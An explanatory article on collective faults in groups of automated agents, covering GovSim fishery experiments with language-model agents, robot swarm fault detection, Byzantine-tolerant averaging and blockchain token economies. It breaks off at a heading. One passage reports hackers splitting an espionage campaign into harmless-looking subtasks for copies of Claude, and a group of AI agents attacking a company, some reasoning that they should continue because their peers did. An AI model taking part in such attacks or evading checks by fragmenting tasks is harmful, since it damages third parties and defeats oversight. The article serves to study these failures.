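# How to halt or isolate a population of automated agents when the fault is collective

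## What is a collective fault, and what are the ways to stop one?

A collective fault is harmful behaviour by a group of automated agents that cannot be fixed by finding and replacing one faulty member. Engineers can repair a broken machine that way, but in a collective fault every member may be working as its designers intended. The agents may be robots, trading programs or AI agents. They count as a population if they share an environment, a resource, a communication channel or an underlying model, so that one member's actions or failures affect the others.

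A collective fault can be a common-cause fault or an interaction fault. In a common-cause fault, many members fail together because they share a model, a sensor bias, an instruction or an input. If every altimeter in a drone fleet reads two metres too high, the whole fleet flies two metres too low. In an interaction fault, each member follows its own rules, but the way they respond to one another causes the fault. For example, a trading program that sells when prices fall pushes the price down a little further, which makes programs with similar rules sell too. The market can drop a long way without an error in any of them. US share prices went through a similar spiral in the "flash crash" of May 2010.

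Operators, meaning the people or organisations that run agents and can stop them, have four main ways to intervene:

- Exclusion removes an identified member, or its influence, while the rest of the population carries on. Robots in a swarm can ignore a neighbour whose position reports keep contradicting everyone else's.
- Quarantine cuts the links between part of a population and the rest, without deciding which member is at fault. A company might disconnect one department's AI agents from a shared message board after strange instructions start to circulate there.
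- A halt stops the activity of a whole population, for a time or for good. The crew of a drone light show lands every drone when the wind gets up.
- A circuit breaker is a rule fixed in advance that slows or pauses a whole system when an aggregate measure passes a threshold. Stock exchanges suspend trading when an index falls by a set percentage.

A trigger is the measure and threshold that set off a halt, a quarantine or a slowdown. Stopping also requires a safe state, in which a stopped agent does no further harm, such as a landed drone or an order that waits. A drone that cuts its motors at fifty metres is not in a safe state, because it will fall.

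### The replacement test

A fault is collective if the harm persists no matter which single member the operator replaces with a correct one. If replacing one particular member ends the harm, the fault is individual, and excluding that member is enough.

A population with five independently broken robots also fails the test, since replacing one leaves four. The operator then has to repeat the swap for each member that violates its own specification. The fault is collective only if the harm continues after all of those repairs, or if most of the population turns out to need repair. The replacements must also come from a different source, because a new drone with the same make of altimeter has the same two-metre error.

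Suppose a thousand AI agents use one online service. Each agent may make up to 100 calls (single requests) a day, and all the agents share a pool of 50,000 calls. The individual limits add up to 100,000, twice the pool, which causes no trouble as long as most agents stay well below their limit. One day each agent makes 60 calls. Every agent is within its limit, but total demand is 60,000 calls. If the calls arrive evenly through the day, the pool is empty after 20 hours and the last 10,000 calls fail.

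Replacing one agent with a correct one achieves nothing, because 60 calls a day is already correct behaviour. Removing one agent only brings demand down to 59,940 calls. Even if use were uneven and the heaviest user made its full 100 calls, removing it would cover only a hundredth of the shortfall. To solve the problem by removal alone, the operator must remove at least 167 agents, because 833 agents make 49,980 calls, within the limit of 50,000, while 834 make 50,040. The operator can't use the logs to choose which 167, because all thousand agents have the same record. Removing any 167 would work, but this amounts to a ration of 60 calls for most agents and none for the rest. An even ration would be 50,000 / 1,000 = 50 calls each.

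On another day, 999 agents make 40 calls each, and one agent, stuck in a loop, makes 20,040. The total is again 60,000, but this time the replacement test identifies the faulty agent, because swapping it for a working one reduces demand to 40,000. An operator who watches only the total cannot tell the two days apart, although excluding an agent would help only on the second.

Exclusion needs a reason to pick one member over another. A halt needs only the total and a threshold, and a ration needs only the size of the pool and the number of agents, so both work even when no individual agent is at fault. But both are indiscriminate. A halt at 50,000 calls stops all thousand agents, including any whose work is urgent. It gives somebody time to change the limit, but without that change the same agents will try to make 60,000 calls again tomorrow.

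As described, the example is a common-cause fault because one shared instruction, the limit of 100, is too high for the pool. It becomes an interaction fault once the agents adapt to each other. Agents that find the pool empty in the evening may move their calls to the morning, which empties the pool earlier and gives the remaining agents a reason to start earlier still.

### AI agents and the models they share

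A current AI agent is a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) that runs in a loop with tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes a three-step loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome before starting again. Software around the model turns its output into actions and feeds the results back in. The loop lets an agent work through a long task and change course on the way, whereas a plain chatbot answers and waits.

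Many agents share one model because training a capable model is expensive and starting another copy is cheap. An operator who wants fifty agents will usually run fifty copies with different instructions. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, describe teams of language-model agents as typically several instances of one model. They also cite research in which different models gave strikingly similar outputs, so buying from several suppliers may diversify a population less than expected.

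Experiments show that agents can produce a fault just by being alike. In one test, two copies of the model Qwen3.5-35B had ten steps to collect eight targets without exchanging messages, and a target counted only if exactly one of them picked it. Their prompts were identical except that one agent was labelled Leader and the other Follower. Using ReAct, a standard prompting method in which the model reasons about what it sees and then acts, the pair finished the task in 40.7% of episodes. The copies tended to go for the same target, collide, correct themselves in the same way and collide again.

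If two agents choose independently from the same probability distribution over K targets, they pick the same one with probability Σpₖ², which is never less than 1/K. With eight targets, their chance of choosing different ones on the first step is at most 7/8. Two agents that never collide need four steps, starting with eight, six, four and two targets left. The chance of avoiding a collision in all four is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 0.27. These limits hold for any model and prompt that give both agents the same distribution.

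In a very small group, an improvement after replacing one agent does not prove that the agent was at fault, so the operator should also test replacing the other agent instead. Yuan and colleagues also ran pairs in which one agent used ReAct and the other used a method that first predicts its partner's move. Success rose to 97.3% when one of the two agents had the new method and to 74.0% when the other had it. Either replacement removed more than half of the failures, even though the two original ReAct agents were copies of each other and neither was broken.

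### GovSim: populations that exhaust a shared resource

The best-studied collective fault among language-model agents comes from GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). Piatti, Jin and colleagues built it for *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) to test whether such agents can manage a common resource. In the fishery version, five agents, all running the same model, share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The simulation then carries out all the catches at once and makes them public, and the agents talk freely. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake is dead. A run lasts at most twelve months. Two other versions, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same mathematics.

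The sustainable catch is the largest amount x that lets the remaining fish grow back to at least the present stock h, so 2(h − x) ≥ h. This is half the stock, or 50 tons from a full lake, which is 10 tons per agent. The researchers wrote the instructions to avoid priming the agents for either greed or cooperation.

Most populations destroyed the resource. With eight of the models in the main results, the population never lasted the full twelve months in any of the three versions, and most of these collapsed in about the first month. GPT-4o did best, lasting the full period in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo with 40%. The fault lay partly in the shared model, since models choosing a catch in isolation picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. The interaction between agents also contributed. Agents that could not talk overused the resource by 22%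 more than agents that could.

The harm depends on the total these agents take. Each agent may also be partly at fault for planning badly, as one expects of a common-cause fault. But if only one agent takes 20 tons and the other four take 10 each, 40 tons remain in the lake and grow back to 80, whereas nothing remains if all five take 20.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, saw this with the small model GPT-4o-mini. Five copies each took 20 tons and emptied the lake in the first month, so there was no heaviest user to remove. The researchers then mixed models within a population, which amounts to the replacement test, though with few runs and only in the fishery.

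| Population | Mean survival in months (maximum 12) | Share of runs that lasted 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | none |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 | none |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | none |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 | about a third |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | all |
| 5 DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 | all |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 | none |
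| 5 GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | all |

Replacing one GPT-4o-mini with the far more careful DeepSeek-V3 hardly helped, and it took four replacements to make survival reliable. But among four copies of GPT-4-turbo, a single GPT-4o-mini ruined the lake, and a fifth GPT-4-turbo in its place would have saved it, so the fault in that population lay with one agent. Among four copies of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini did no lasting damage, because the others persuaded it to lower its catch to a sustainable level and fished less themselves when they had to. Whether an agent counts as the faulty member can therefore depend on which other agents are in the population.

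Piatti and colleagues also tested a deliberate culprit. They let four GPT-4o agents settle for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. Excluding such newcomers would clearly help, but at best it would restore the original rate, at which nearly half of the populations still collapse.

Changing every agent at once helped more. When the researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory stating the catch above which the stock would shrink if every agent exceeded it, populations survived four months longer on average. In the replication by Curvo and colleagues, the same sentence raised GPT-4o-mini's survival time from one month to twelve. *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al., 2026), a separate replication, found that prompts with explicit numbers consistently worked better than abstract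 ethical ones. A number that applies to every agent works like the ration of 50 calls in the earlier example.

Newer models do better in some conditions, although the set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran eight models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher fishery where each agent needs seven units a round to stay active. When fish were plentiful, 72.5% of the populations that could not make laws reached the twelfth round with at least one agent still active. When the lake's capacity shrank to 56 units, only 20% did. Yuan and colleagues, who allowed no communication, found that with ReAct the resource lasted on average only 26.5% of the twelve rounds. So the fault persists in models newer than those of 2024, at least when resources are short or the agents cannot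 talk.

Rehm's shrunken lake also shows what happens with exclusion when no single agent is at fault. The lake yields 28 units a round, which is enough for four agents but not five. When the agents could write and vote on their own laws, they often proposed expelling someone, but across all levels of scarcity they passed only 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named the agent to be expelled. A common reserve of 100 units worked better in the shrunken lake. All five agents survived in 10 of 40 runs because they voted to divide the reserve among themselves.

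### Goals and capabilities that no member has

Agents can exhaust a fishery without any of them having ambitious goals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that agents working together, openly or in secret, may end up with "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". If this is right, every agent can pass a check for bad intentions or dangerous skills even though the population has both.

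Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that events have confirmed the warning. One of his cases is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which hackers had its model Claude split the work into pieces that each looked harmless and hand them to other copies of Claude. Because the hackers supplied the goal, the case supports the claim about capabilities but doesn't test the claim about goals. The July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face by a group of OpenAI's agents is a closer fit. Some of those agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it.

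The evidence on capabilities is mixed as well. Anderson reports a test by Anthropic in which coordinated groups of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as agents working separately, once the researchers accounted for how much text each set-up had processed. He plausibly expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where many agents can act before the defenders respond, but the test does not show this.

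Anderson sees two ways a whole group of agents might suddenly turn harmful, which match the two kinds of collective fault. Something in a shared environment, such as a codebase that hundreds of agents read, may trigger the same bad behaviour in all of them, or the behaviour may spread from agent to agent through their messages. Developers' pre-release tests would catch little of either. By Anderson's count, the only multi-agent evaluations in the safety documents that developers publish with their models are a simulated vending-machine business and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5.

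## How does a robot swarm detect and exclude a faulty member?

A robot swarm is a large group of simple robots without a central controller. Each robot reacts only to what it senses nearby and to messages from its neighbours. Many researchers have assumed that swarms inherently tolerate faults, because if one robot breaks down, dozens of identical ones carry on. This belief is still common. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the fault tolerance of swarms to their ability to act together without central control. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (Zhu, Oguz and colleagues, 2024) more cautiously credits swarms with "some degree of inherent fault tolerance".

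The belief is roughly right for robots that die outright. It is wrong for robots that half work.

### How one broken robot holds back a swarm

Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, examined the possible faults in a swarm whose task was to find a beacon and surround it. They combined six kinds of fault, from a dead motor to a complete power failure, with five things the swarm had to do, such as staying together and moving towards the beacon. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious effect. In all six serious cases, a robot could no longer travel but its radio still worked. The other robots used radio contact to stay together, so they kept turning back towards the stranded robot, which anchored the swarm. A complete power failure was the least harmful fault, because the other robots drove round the dead one.

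Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured the anchoring effect on ten e-pucks, small wheeled robots made for teaching. The group had to travel to an infrared beacon, but each robot could sense only whether the beacon's light reached it, not where the beacon was. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade did, and this difference moved a group of at least five robots towards the beacon. To keep the group together, any robot that had gone 2.5 seconds without having to avoid something turned towards the infrared signals of the others.

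The researchers disabled one or two robots, either shutting them down completely or stopping only their motors, and timed how long the others took to leave them behind. They did ten runs of each kind.

| Fault | Mean time until the swarm broke free |
|---|---|
| None (time to move past a robot that causes no delay) | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
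| One robot with dead motors only | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with dead motors only | 1,279 seconds; the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

Larger swarms take longer to leave a broken robot behind. In this swarm, speed falls with the square root of the number of robots, N, while the diameter of the group grows with the square root of N. The swarm therefore has to travel further at a lower speed, and the time it needs grows in proportion to N. Ten robots take 879 seconds, or 87.9 seconds per robot.

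Bjerknes and Winfield turned this into a reliability figure. They assumed that the swarm can free itself as long as at least 90% of its robots work, and that a robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails. The reliability R is then the probability that at least k = 0.9N robots are still working when the swarm breaks free:

R = Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to N, where p = e^(−t/T), t = 87.9N seconds and T = 28,800 seconds (eight hours).

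A swarm of 40 robots needs 3,516 seconds, nearly an hour, to break free. Each robot has about an 11.5% chance of failing in that time, so the expected number of failures is 4.6, but the model allows only four. The swarm's reliability is only about 0.5, compared with 0.9 for a swarm of 20. The expected number of failures during one escape grows roughly with the square of the swarm's size, because a larger swarm has more robots and takes longer to break free. The number of failures it can tolerate grows only in proportion to its size. With these figures, expected failures overtake tolerable ones at about 33 robots. More reliable robots raise this limit, and if they run for 24 hours between failures, a swarm of 70 still reaches a reliability of 0.9.

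The exact numbers are uncertain, because the 90% threshold comes from trials with ten robots and the eight hours from a two-year record of 13 robots of other makes. But the conclusion that a large enough swarm of this kind will stop doesn't depend on either number. Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that swarms need something like an immune response, in which working robots find the faulty ones and deal with them.

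### Robots that watch their neighbours

The simplest approach is to have every robot keep signalling that it is working. *From Fireflies to Fault Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, by Anders Christensen and colleagues at the IRIDIA laboratory in Brussels, describes a version based on fireflies, some species of which flash in unison. Each robot flashes its lights at regular intervals and adjusts its timing to the flashes around it until the whole group is in step. A robot that then stays dark while its neighbours flash has probably failed. In tests on real robots and in simulation, the other robots detected failed ones correctly and promptly.

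A robot with dead wheels and working lights keeps flashing, so the method misses it even though it can hold the swarm in place. The fault that the method does catch, one that stops the flashing, hardly matters. *Fault Detection in Autonomous Robots* describes a partial remedy in which robots monitor themselves and deliberately stop flashing when they find something wrong. This works only for faults that a robot can recognise in itself.

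Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, have the robots judge each other's behaviour instead. The procedure runs in ten-second rounds:

1. Each robot describes every neighbour within a metre by six yes-or-no features. Two record whether the neighbour has other robots close by or a little further off, two record whether it is moving and whether it changes direction, and two record whether it turns when others are near and when nobody is near. Robots exchange these descriptions and settle differences by majority vote.
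2. Each robot counts how many neighbours show each of the 64 possible patterns and feeds the counts into a small model of the immune system. In the model, "effector" cells attack a pattern and "regulatory" cells suppress the attack. The regulatory cells multiply more slowly, so they can hold their own only where a pattern is abundant. If they outnumber the effector cells, the robot accepts the pattern as normal. Otherwise it classifies the pattern as abnormal.
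3. After nine seconds, each robot takes the more frequent of its verdicts on each neighbour. The robots spend the last second voting, and a verdict with more than five votes spreads through the swarm.

The robots treat common behaviour as normal and rare behaviour as a sign of a fault, so nobody has to specify what correct behaviour looks like.

The researchers tested this in a detailed simulation of 20 e-puck robots, one of them faulty, using seven kinds of fault and five tasks. When all the robots were doing the same simple thing, such as flocking or gathering, the swarm correctly identified the faulty robot for an average of 89% of the time across five of the seven faults. Those five included all the motor faults, so the method does detect a robot that anchors the swarm. The rate fell to 55% when proximity sensors were stuck at zero, and to 32% when the sensor for the distance and direction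 of other robots was scrambled. When the robots were foraging, the rate for the scrambled sensor was only 1%. Many of these misses are harmless, because the robot wasn't using the broken sensor for its task or because the others moved out of its way. The method can't detect a fault that leaves behaviour unchanged, but such a fault does no damage until the task changes.

In runs without any fault, the swarm classified its members as normal 97 to 99% of the time, a false-alarm rate of 1 to 3%. In a swarm of 20 with one faulty robot, a 2% rate would put an average of 0.38 healthy robots under suspicion at any moment, compared with 0.89 faulty robots. If the false-alarm rate is the same when a faulty robot is present, about three in ten suspected robots would be healthy. A longer observation period reduces false alarms but delays detection, so the right setting depends on whether losing a healthy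 robot or keeping a faulty one does more harm.

*Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots Based on Behavioral Outlier Detection* (Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen, 2019) later tested the approach on seven real robots performing three tasks. The robots reliably detected sensor and motor faults in one another, even when the researchers changed the swarm's behaviour during a run. The swarm was small, but the results show that the method works with real noise as well as simulated noise.

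More recent work tries to act before a robot disrupts the others. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) observes that many faults build up slowly, as when a part wears out. It compares resolving such faults early with reacting once they have taken hold, and finds that early action did as well or better in almost all cases tested.

Once a swarm has detected a faulty robot, it still has to exclude it. A working robot might drag it away, which Bjerknes and Winfield mention as an option for dead robots. An easier method is for the neighbours to ignore its signals. In the e-puck experiment, a robot with dead motors held the others back only because they kept responding to its infrared light. If they ignored the light, the robot would become an ordinary obstacle, and the delay should fall from 879 seconds to about the 387 seconds for a dead robot.

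### Limiting a neighbour's influence without identifying it

A robot can also protect itself without working out which robot is at fault. This matters most with Byzantine robots, which behave in arbitrarily wrong ways through malfunction or malice. A Byzantine robot may send false data, such as reporting different positions to two neighbours, or vote against a healthy neighbour.

Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that a group of n members, f of them Byzantine, can reach consensus (agree on one value by exchanging messages, without a central authority) only if n > 3f. Four robots can therefore tolerate one Byzantine member, and a hundred can tolerate 33.

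When messages may arrive late, a swarm of n robots can tolerate f Byzantine robots only if n > 3f. A robot can't wait for all n reports, because the Byzantine robots may never send theirs, so it has to decide after n − f. But the missing reports may come from correct robots that are slow, in which case f of the reports it has are false and n − 2f are true. The true reports outnumber the false ones only if n − 2f > f, or n > 3f. The limit also holds when messages arrive on time, unless the robots can sign them in a way that others can't forge. A blockchain provides such signatures, among other things.

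For values that robots average, such as a position, a speed or a distance, a widely used protection is W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced), a rule that Heath LeBlanc and colleagues developed in the early 2010s. A robot that wants to withstand up to f false neighbours repeats the following steps:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Among the values above its own, it discards the f highest, or all of them if there are fewer than f. It likewise discards the f lowest among those below its own.
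3. It averages the remaining values with its own and adopts the result.

Suppose the robots are estimating the distance to a beacon in metres, and f = 1. A robot whose own estimate is 11 receives estimates of 10, 11, 12 and 90. It discards the highest, 90, and the lowest, 10, then averages the rest with its own value, which gives (11 + 11 + 12) / 3 = 11.33. Without trimming, the average of all five values would be 26.8.

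The robot has also discarded a correct value, the 10, and it hasn't determined whether the sender of the 90 is faulty. It doesn't need to, because a Byzantine robot can get a false value past the rule only by keeping it within the range of the correct values, where it does little harm. The sender of the 90 stays in the swarm but has lost its influence, which is the kind of exclusion that matters here.

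The rule works only if the robots have enough of the right connections. A (2f + 1)-robust communication graph, the map of which robots receive messages from which, is sufficient. In such a graph, for any two groups with no robot in common, at least one contains a robot with 2f + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group. Up to f of these neighbours may be Byzantine, which leaves at least f + 1 correct ones. If the correct neighbours' values all lie on the same side of the robot's own, trimming removes at most f of them, so at least one gets through.

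Robots can fail to agree even when the graph is connected. For example, ten robots might form two groups of five, with each robot hearing the other four in its group and one robot in the other group. One group starts at 10 and the other at 20. With f = 1, each robot discards the one value that differs from the rest as the extreme and keeps its own, so the groups never agree, even though no robot is faulty. Robots that move gain and lose neighbours all the time, so a swarm that satisfies the condition at the start may not do so a minute later.

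### What happens when most robots share the fault

If every robot in the beacon example has the same faulty sensor, which adds 5 metres to each reading, the robot that read 11 now reads 16 and receives 15, 16, 17 and 95. It discards 15 and 95 and arrives at 16.33, which is the earlier result plus 5. Adding the same amount to every value doesn't change their order, so the rule discards the same robots' values as before and the full error remains in the result. If the wild robot disappears and the others all read exactly 16, the rule discards nothing, even though every robot is wrong by 5 metres.

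A lone robot with a working sensor fares worse. If it reads the correct 11 while its four neighbours read 15, 16, 16 and 17, a neighbour at 16 discards both the 11 and the 17 and moves to 15.67, so the only correct reading has no influence on it. The correct robot has no values below its own to discard, so it drops only the 17, averages 11, 15, 16 and 16, and moves to 14.5. After one round it has taken on 3.5 of the 5 metres of error.

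The bound n > 3f doesn't help either, because a sensor fault in every robot makes f equal to n.

The immune-inspired method should fail in the same way, since it also treats the majority's behavior as normal. If 19 robots out of 20 had the same jammed wheel and drove in circles, the swarm would single out the one robot that drove straight. This prediction follows from the method's rule, but Tarapore and colleagues did not test it, because they put each fault into only one robot. A milder form of the error did occur in two of their simulated flocking runs, where the swarm classified between one and five healthy robots as abnormal. Because of where they started, these robots needed 40 to 120 seconds to find a flock that the others had joined within 30.

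The researchers also had all 20 robots switch from one behaviour to another, sometimes all at once, and false alarms stayed at or below 1%. Operators want this when they give the swarm a new task, but a bad software update that changed the behaviour of all 20 robots could also go undetected.

Early confidence in swarms rested partly on leaving out faults that all the robots share. Winfield and Nembrini argued that swarms are robust partly because they have no "common-mode failure point", meaning no single fault that disables everything. A swarm does lack a central computer whose failure would stop every robot. But their robots were identical, so a design error would be present in all of them. Their study covered random faults in one or a few robots and treated design errors as a separate, harder problem. Recent work often has the same focus. Jin and colleagues, for example, tested their controller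 in simulation against failures of individual robots, then checked its main behaviours on real ones.

Automatic replacement doesn't fix a fault that all the robots share, either. In the system that Zhu and colleagues built, robots form a temporary hierarchy, and if the robot at the top fails, the nearest one takes over with the same goals. But all the robots run the same program, so if the program has an error, the replacement has it too.

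These methods also miss interaction faults. In the simulated fishery that five copies of GPT-4o-mini emptied, all the catches were equal, so comparing the agents would have revealed nothing wrong.

To catch a shared fault, the robots need a standard of normal behaviour that doesn't come from the current majority. *A Survey on Swarming With Micro Air Vehicles* describes a method by Li and Parker that learns a model of expected behaviour and checks each robot against it. If the model comes from robots known to be healthy, this check could flag every member of a swarm at once. However, Tarapore, Lima and colleagues point out in *To err is robotic, to tolerate immunological* that normal behaviour changes as robots learn or their surroundings change, and that designers may not be able to describe it beforehand. This problem led to the immune-inspired approach. A fixed standard could therefore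 flag a healthy swarm that has only adapted. If all 20 robots are faulty, excluding them means stopping the whole swarm.

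## What does a blockchain add to the exclusion of faulty robots?

When robots exclude a neighbour through local messages, one part of the swarm may ignore a robot that another part still trusts. A blockchain gives all the robots the same list of readings and the same verdict on each one. Researchers at IRIDIA, the laboratory behind the firefly method, have developed this idea with colleagues elsewhere since 2018.

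### A shared record and a program that every robot runs

A blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, is a record that many computers keep jointly, with no central computer. In a swarm, each robot stores a full copy. To add an entry, called a transaction, a robot signs it with a secret key and passes it to the robots within radio range. The signature prevents other robots from writing in its name. The robots collect transactions into blocks. Each block contains a short fingerprint computed from the block before it, so if anyone alters an old entry, the fingerprint in the next block no longer matches.

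Two groups of robots that are out of contact with each other may add different blocks, which creates a fork in the chain. When the groups meet, they all adopt the longer chain, and transactions that appear only in the shorter one go back into the queue.

A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that every participant runs. The robots send it readings or votes. Because they all run it on the same entries in the same order, they reach the same estimate and exclude the same robots.

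### Blacklisting robots that contradict their own record

*Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2018) reports the first test, a simulation in which 20 e-puck robots had to agree on whether black or white tiles were more common on a floor of 400. Each robot explored, voted for a colour, and then formed a new opinion based on the opinions of others. The paper compares three voting strategies designed by Valentini and colleagues, each with and without a blockchain.

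In the blockchain version, the contract computes and records each robot's new opinion. A Byzantine robot in this study always votes black. The first time it does so while its recorded opinion is white, the contract blacklists it and ignores its votes for the rest of the run. A correct robot always votes for its recorded opinion, so the rule never blacklists one.

Between none and nine of the 20 robots were Byzantine (up to 45%), and 66% of the tiles were white. The success rate was how often all the correct robots agreed on white. Under two of the strategies, in which robots copy a random opinion or the majority opinion, a few Byzantine robots pushed the success rate below chance when there was no blockchain, but with a blockchain it stayed above chance for almost every number of Byzantine robots.

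The blacklist failed under the third strategy, in which a robot changes its opinion only if another robot reports stronger evidence. The Byzantine robots reported perfect evidence for black, so the rules allowed them to keep their opinion, and they never contradicted their record. The contract could check whether a robot followed the rules, but not whether its report of the floor's colour was true.

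### Filtering readings by their distance from the average

In *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*, Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2020) gave 20 simulated robots the harder task of estimating the share of white tiles. In the tests with Byzantine robots, the true share was 75%, and up to seven robots (35%) always reported 0%. The contract collected 20 readings at a time, discarded any that lay more than 20 percentage points from its current estimate, and averaged the rest. The paper compares this method with plain averaging among neighbours and with W-MSR, the trimming rule described earlier, set to discard the two highest and two lowest values.

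Without Byzantine robots, all three methods had a mean error below 8 points. Under plain averaging, a single Byzantine robot typically added more than 10 points to the correct robots' error. W-MSR tolerated about three Byzantine robots, and seven had little effect on the contract when the runs lasted a fixed 1,000 seconds.

In another test, a run ended as soon as the contract detected that its estimate had settled. The contract did poorly, with a mean error of about 20 points when seven robots were Byzantine. This is probably because it accepts every reading in its first round, when it has no estimate to compare them with. Thirteen readings of 75% and seven of 0% average 48.75%, so the estimate starts there and has to rise.

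The contract's clearest advantage was against Sybil attacks, in which one robot forges many identities. A single attacker that invented a new identity every second defeated both plain averaging and W-MSR. The contract requires a deposit of 40 units of digital currency with each reading, and robots earn this currency by adding blocks or by sending accepted readings. A new identity has no currency, so it can't send anything. The researchers relied on this reasoning and didn't simulate forged identities in the blockchain runs. The attackers in those runs sent as many readings as they could afford, and the estimate stayed reliable.

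### How the token economy works

In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (*Science Robotics*, 2023), Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo turned the deposits into a full system of rewards and penalties and tested it on real robots. The contract pays every robot 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Sending a reading costs 40 tokens, so a robot can afford its first one after two payments.

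Suppose 16 robots have already estimated that 25% of the tiles are white. The next round then runs as follows:

1. Each robot sends a new reading with a stake of 40 tokens, which makes 640 tokens in all. Thirteen readings are close to 25%, and three Byzantine robots send 0%.
2. The contract compares each reading with the current estimate and discards the three zeros because they are too far away.
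3. The average of the 13 remaining readings becomes the new estimate.
4. The three Byzantine robots lose their stakes, 120 tokens in total. The other 13 robots get their 40 tokens back plus an equal share of the 120, or about 9.2 tokens each.

A Byzantine robot that has spent its money must wait for two more basic payments before it can send another reading, and each wait is about four times as long as the one before. In ten-hour simulations, each Byzantine robot sent about five readings in the first hour and only about two in the remaining nine. The robot loses its influence on the estimate, but the contract never expels it, and it continues to drive around and store the blockchain.

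The experiments used up to 24 real robots and up to 120 simulated ones, with 25% of the tiles white. With 24 robots, the median error was 0.6 points when none were Byzantine and stayed below 2.2 points when nine (37.5%) were. It stayed below 3 points in swarms of up to 120 robots, a quarter of them Byzantine.

The experiment compared the blockchain's result with a plain average of all the robots' readings, calculated after the run. A plain average has no defence against faulty readings. If nine of 24 robots report 0%, it comes to about 15.6%, an error of 9.4 points. The experiment therefore shows that filtering works on real robots with a blockchain, but it does not show that the blockchain filters better than W-MSR, for which the evidence is the 2020 simulation.

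The penalties also affected some correct robots. In one run, two of them earned far fewer tokens than the rest because they had sent inaccurate readings early on, when they had sampled little of the floor.

### Agreeing on places, and defending against coordinated attackers

The contracts so far handle a single number. *A Generic Framework for Byzantine-tolerant Consensus Achievement in Robot Swarms* (Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other kinds of observation, such as the coordinates of a food source. A robot that finds food proposes a location. Other robots drive there, check, and vote yes or no, each with a deposit. Once the deposits on a proposal are large enough, the side with the larger total wins, and its members split the losers' deposits equally.

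The simulations used 15 robots, of which one to five (up to a third) were malicious and reported a false location. All the others had wheel or positioning faults of varying severity. The new method had lower errors than both plain averaging and a version of W-MSR that discarded the five most distant reports, and its errors didn't grow with the number of malicious robots. The study shows the errors only in a graph. The older methods needed 10 to 15 measurements to reach agreement, but the new one needed many more because robots had to visit each proposed site.

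In a second test, with 14 faulty robots and one malicious one, the malicious robot gradually lost all its money. Among the faulty robots, the worse the fault was, the less money the robot ended up with. The balances therefore give a rough diagnosis, which an operator could use to repair the poorest robots first.

A later paper from the same group, *Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), points out that the tile-counting contracts came with no formal guarantee and that a small group of robots could coordinate its votes to gain tokens and power. Its own contract accepts a decision only when two-thirds of the tokens available for it are in play. A higher threshold would let attackers with under a third of the tokens block every decision by staying silent, and a lower one would let them supply a majority of the required tokens and force a false result. In tests on 12 real robots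 with up to four attackers, the robots had to agree on the colour of a landmark, and they rejected every proposal from the attackers.

*Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes a way round the 2023 filter. The contract's rules are visible to all the robots, so an attacker can read the current estimate and report a value just inside the limit. In simulations, robots that always reported 9 points below the average escaped detection and pulled the estimate towards zero. Strobel and colleagues had foreseen this attack but expected it to do limited damage while attackers were in the minority. They suggested that robots first commit to a reading in encoded form and reveal it only after all of them have committed.

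Zakir and colleagues instead had each robot use its own private method to list suspects, and the contract removed any robot that appeared on at least half the lists. But when the swarm started with attackers of this subtle kind, they still made up about a third of it later on.

### What it costs to run

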